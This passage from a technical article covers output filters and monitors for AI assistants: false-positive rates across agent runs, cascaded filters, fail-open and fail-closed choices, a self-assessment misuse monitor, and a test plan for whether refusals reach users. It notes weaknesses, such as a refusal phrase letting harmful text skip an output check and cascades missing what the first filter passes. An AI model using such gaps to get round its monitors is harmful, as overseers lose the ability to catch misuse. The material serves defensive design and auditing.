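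That is a large improvement without an added layer. It doesn't show how many of the remaining switches are mistakes, because Anthropic still intends to block some professional research. The company says that without a broad filter, it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months.

### How false positives add up

A false-positive rate that looks tiny for one check can be high for a whole agent run. If a check wrongly blocks harmless text with probability *p*, it lets the text through with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent checks all let it through is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false block is:

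1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls, each with an input check and an output check, and every check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If all 100 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the two checks on each call always make the same mistakes, they are equivalent to 50 checks, and the chance is about 4.9%. To keep the chance below 1% with 100 independent checks, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

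Errors in different calls are rarely independent, because the pipeline sends much of the same conversation each time. So fewer runs will hit a false block than the formula predicts, but those that do are likely to be blocked repeatedly.

The developer can also change how the filters combine. If either filter can block, two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful text together miss 1%. If both must flag the text to block it, the chance of a false block on one call falls to one in a million at the rates above, but the pair misses 19% of harmful text. A cascade has the same weakness, because the second filter runs only on what the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let the probe, their first filter, flag freely. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, roughly 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally flagged.

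Developers can also set a limit on false alarms and calibrate the monitor to stay within it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that check a conversation after each turn. All of them stayed within the chosen false-alarm rate, but how much harm they caught depended heavily on whether the underlying classifier had been trained to judge unfinished text. For an agent, the developer should set the limit for the whole run, because that is what the user experiences.

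### What to do with a flagged answer

A filter's score doesn't have to trigger an immediate block. This table compares what five designs do when a filter wrongly flags a refusal.

| Design | What happens to the refusal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block at once | The user never sees it | Every false positive does damage |
| Send it to a slower check | It arrives late if the second check passes it | Delay, and the second check may make the same mistake |
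| Ask the model to rewrite it | The user gets a new refusal, if it passes | Another model call, and possibly a vaguer answer |
| Verify a refusal label | It arrives if the guard agrees that it is a safe refusal | The guard can misjudge it |
| Replace it with a fixed message | The user learns that the request wasn't completed | The specific reason and advice are lost |

Blocking immediately is simple and fast, and it suits a filter that is rarely wrong or a danger too serious to risk a delay. In other cases, a slower check is usually worth adding. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides clear cases and only scores between the thresholds go to a larger model. The developer should set the upper threshold carefully, because a refusal that repeats a dangerous request may score above it and be blocked without the larger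 model checking it.

A refusal label could prevent many of these mistakes, but only if the filter verifies the label. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tests of Jev, a refusal phrase was enough for an answer to skip the output check, even if harmful instructions followed. A guard model can judge the answer directly. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that reads the request and the answer, rates the safety of each, and separately decides whether the answer is a refusal.

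A developer could use the label like this:

1. The assistant's model marks its answer as "declined" in a separate field.
2. The guard reads the request and the answer, but not the label, which might influence its judgement.
3. If the guard finds a refusal with no harmful content, the answer goes out.
4. If the guard finds harmful content, the answer goes to a slower check, whatever the label says.
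5. If the guard finds no harmful content but disagrees with the label, the answer goes out and the log records the disagreement.

The slower check should receive the guard's reason for flagging the text, so that it can distinguish naming a poison from explaining how to make one. If the slower check also flags the text, the application shows a fixed message, which is the last step in any of these designs.

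### When the filter itself fails

A filter can also crash, time out or return a result that the application can't read. The developer has to choose whether the application then stops the answer (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open).

When a filter is down, whether the application blocks unchecked answers or lets them through should depend on what the filter protects against. The application should block them if a single missed answer could help someone build a weapon, expose a medical record or make an agent send money. It can let them through if the filter only looks for swear words in a shopping assistant, since an unchecked answer there does little harm. An agent can combine the two approaches, for instance by continuing to draft an email but waiting to send it until the filter is working again.

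An application that fails closed should still tell the user what happened. It can try the filter once more and, if that fails, show a message such as "A safety check isn't working, so the assistant can't answer right now. Please try again later." Suggesting another try is reasonable in this case. If the conversation may involve a threat to life, the application should also show its stored emergency message.

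A system that fails open needs to send an alert and write a log entry, because users will seldom notice a missing filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how hard it was to review such a gap afterwards. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A record of each unchecked answer would have made the review much easier.

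### A check that records refusals but blocks nothing

A monitor can be useful even if it can't stop an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, its priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

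On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the classifier's ratings were the reference, these figures don't measure how much harm both systems missed. The model is also assessing a conversation it took part in, so something that misled it during the conversation might mislead it again.

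According to Business Today, self-assessment doesn't block requests, and users don't see the results. Anthropic uses other safeguards to block content in real time. This division makes sense because self-assessment wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations it would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990. If each flag caused a block, about 93% of the blocks would be mistakes. Reviewers can cope with the false flags by starting with the high-priority cases.

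The record of whether Claude refused could also help find undelivered refusals, although Zhang and colleagues present the system as a way to detect misuse. A developer could build a similar record and compare it with what the application displayed. The model's record can be wrong, so someone should read a sample of the mismatches before changing any filter.

### Why an average hides lost refusals

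Refusals are a small part of most assistants' traffic, so a filter can handle them badly and still perform well overall. For example, an assistant might give 1,000,000 answers, of which 10,000 are refusals.

| Type of answer | Number | Share blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| All other answers | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.149% | 1,490 |

The overall rate of 0.149% hides the fact that the filter blocks refusals 50 times as often as other answers. Refusals are 1% of all answers but about a third of the blocked ones. If the developer fixed the fault, so that the filter blocked only 0.1% of refusals, the overall rate would fall to 0.1%, a change that is easy to overlook on a dashboard.

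Even the 0.05% block rate that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers can't rule out a problem with refusals. If refusals made up 1% of the traffic, the filter could block 5% of them and nothing else, and the overall rate would still be 0.05%. There is no evidence that this happens, but ruling it out would require counting blocked refusals separately.

Researchers have found gaps of this size between other kinds of text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives. Researchers working on Gemini's probes counted false positives separately for several kinds of traffic, including short harmless prompts that tend to trigger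 filters and long ordinary conversations. An auditor can add refusals as another group.

### A test plan for refusals

The auditor should measure the *delivery rate*, which is the share of the model's correct refusals that reach the user in a form the user can understand. For each test, the auditor needs a record of both the model's original answer and the output shown on the screen or played through the speaker.

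A first test could cover six topics (personal data, company secrets, dangerous chemicals, biology, hacking and self-harm), four languages and five formats (plain text, streamed text, speech, JSON and tool calls). That makes 120 combinations. With ten requests for each, the auditor has 1,200 tests and can run them like this:

1. Write requests that the assistant should decline, and have native speakers check them in each language.
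2. Send each one through the whole pipeline, with the same filters, gateway and interface that users have.
3. Save the model's answer before the output filter reads it, and save what the user receives.
4. Ask a person who sees only the request and the delivered result whether the assistant did what the user asked.
5. Sort the results by topic, language and format.

If the input filter stops a request, the auditor should count that test separately and check whether the notice was clear. The auditor should also separate refusals in the model's own words from those the application replaced with a message. The user gets a reply either way, but a rise in replacements means more people are losing the specific advice in the model's refusal.

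Suppose the model writes 1,000 correct refusals in the 1,200 tests. Of these, 930 arrive intact, the application replaces 40 with a clear message, and 30 are lost, so the delivery rate is 97%. But if 24 of the 30 lost refusals were among the 50 spoken in Hindi, nearly half of the people who needed a spoken refusal in Hindi would get no usable answer.

Ten requests are enough to reveal a fault that severe in one combination, but they may miss a rare one. A combination with no failures in ten independent tests could still lose up to about 26% of its refusals, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 tests, an auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 5%. An auditor can reasonably start with ten tests per combination and add more where a failure appears or where a lost refusal could endanger someone.

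The live model writes a different answer each time, which makes it hard to compare two filters. The developer can instead use a small program that returns prepared refusals, some short and some with reasons and safety advice. The same texts can then be sent through both filters several times. The live test is still necessary, because prepared refusals can't show how the model behaves inside a strict JSON format or an agent's tool call.

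Turning the filters off would raise the delivery rate, so the test also needs harmful answers that a filter should stop. The developer can take these from labelled datasets, which include some harmful answers that open with a refusal. The test should include ordinary answers that contain the same words as the refusals, too. A new filter is better for refusals only if it delivers more of them without letting more harmful answers through.

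A threshold should be tested on different examples from those used to set it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned the thresholds of their tiered system, which then performed slightly better than a single prompt filter, but the gain didn't appear consistently on held-out prompts. The choice of test set also matters. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Jev's average score was 0.98, so moving the threshold changed little. On the harmful questions in XSTest, the average was 0.87, and the same change let many more through.

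The developer should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the filters, the prompt or the interface, and also on a schedule, to catch unannounced filter updates. Each run should include old requests, to detect changes, and new ones, to check whether earlier repairs work beyond the examples that prompted them.
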